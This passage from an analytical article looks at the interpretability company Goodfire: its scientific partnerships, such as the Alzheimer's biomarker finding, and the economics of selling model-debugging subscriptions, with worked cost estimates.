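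One of Goodfire's partners is Arc Institute, a research organisation whose Evo 2 model works on genomes. Goodfire found that it could read a species' place on the tree of life from Evo 2's activations. Biologists already knew the tree, so the finding tested the method rather than adding to biology.

Goodfire's strongest claim concerns a model that Prima Mente trained on epigenetic data, which record the chemical marks that help control which genes are active. By studying this model, Goodfire identified what it describes as a new class of biomarkers, or measurable signs, for detecting Alzheimer's disease. It calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a large, broadly trained model.

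A biomarker could be valuable if it led to a reliable test, but doctors would first need evidence that it works in new patients. In its funding announcement, Goodfire calls these organisations partners and does not give the terms of any agreement, so some of them may pay little or nothing. Some of the work is also a form of debugging, since Goodfire helps its scientific partners reduce confounders, which are misleading patterns such as a difference between hospitals that a model wrongly uses as a sign of disease.

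### The value of an avoided training run

The best argument for debugging is that mistakes in training can be very expensive. Ten Silico users cost $120,000 a year. Suppose that a failed training run costs a large developer $10 million (an invented figure). The subscription then pays for itself if it raises the chance of avoiding one such failure by:

$120,000 ÷ $10,000,000 = 1.2 percentage points a year

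A smaller company that fine-tunes an open model at $5,000 per run would have to avoid 24 wasted runs a year to cover the same subscription. Debugging is therefore worth most to a handful of developers. Most companies that use AI never train a model, and many have no access to the activations of the models they use.

Estimates of the cost of failures can also overstate the value of debugging. Contrary Research, part of a venture capital firm, cites a wrong answer from Google's Bard chatbot in early 2023, after which Google's market value fell by more than $100 billion. But that loss would count toward a debugger's value only if the debugger would have caught the error and cheaper methods would have missed it. Someone checking the answer against a reference source could also have caught it.

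Probes can make research on a failure much cheaper, as they did when Goodfire computed rewards for its hallucination experiment and ranked OLMo's preference data. Those savings were Goodfire's own, and they are not evidence that a customer avoided a failure.

The most direct sign of demand for debugging is that OpenAI lists it, alongside monitoring and alignment, in its description of Goodfire's current assignment. OpenAI spends enough on training for debugging to be worth paying for. But few other companies spend as much, and two of them, Anthropic and Google, already have their own interpretability teams. Goodfire may therefore find it hard to sell debugging to the companies that would gain most from it, even if the tools work well.
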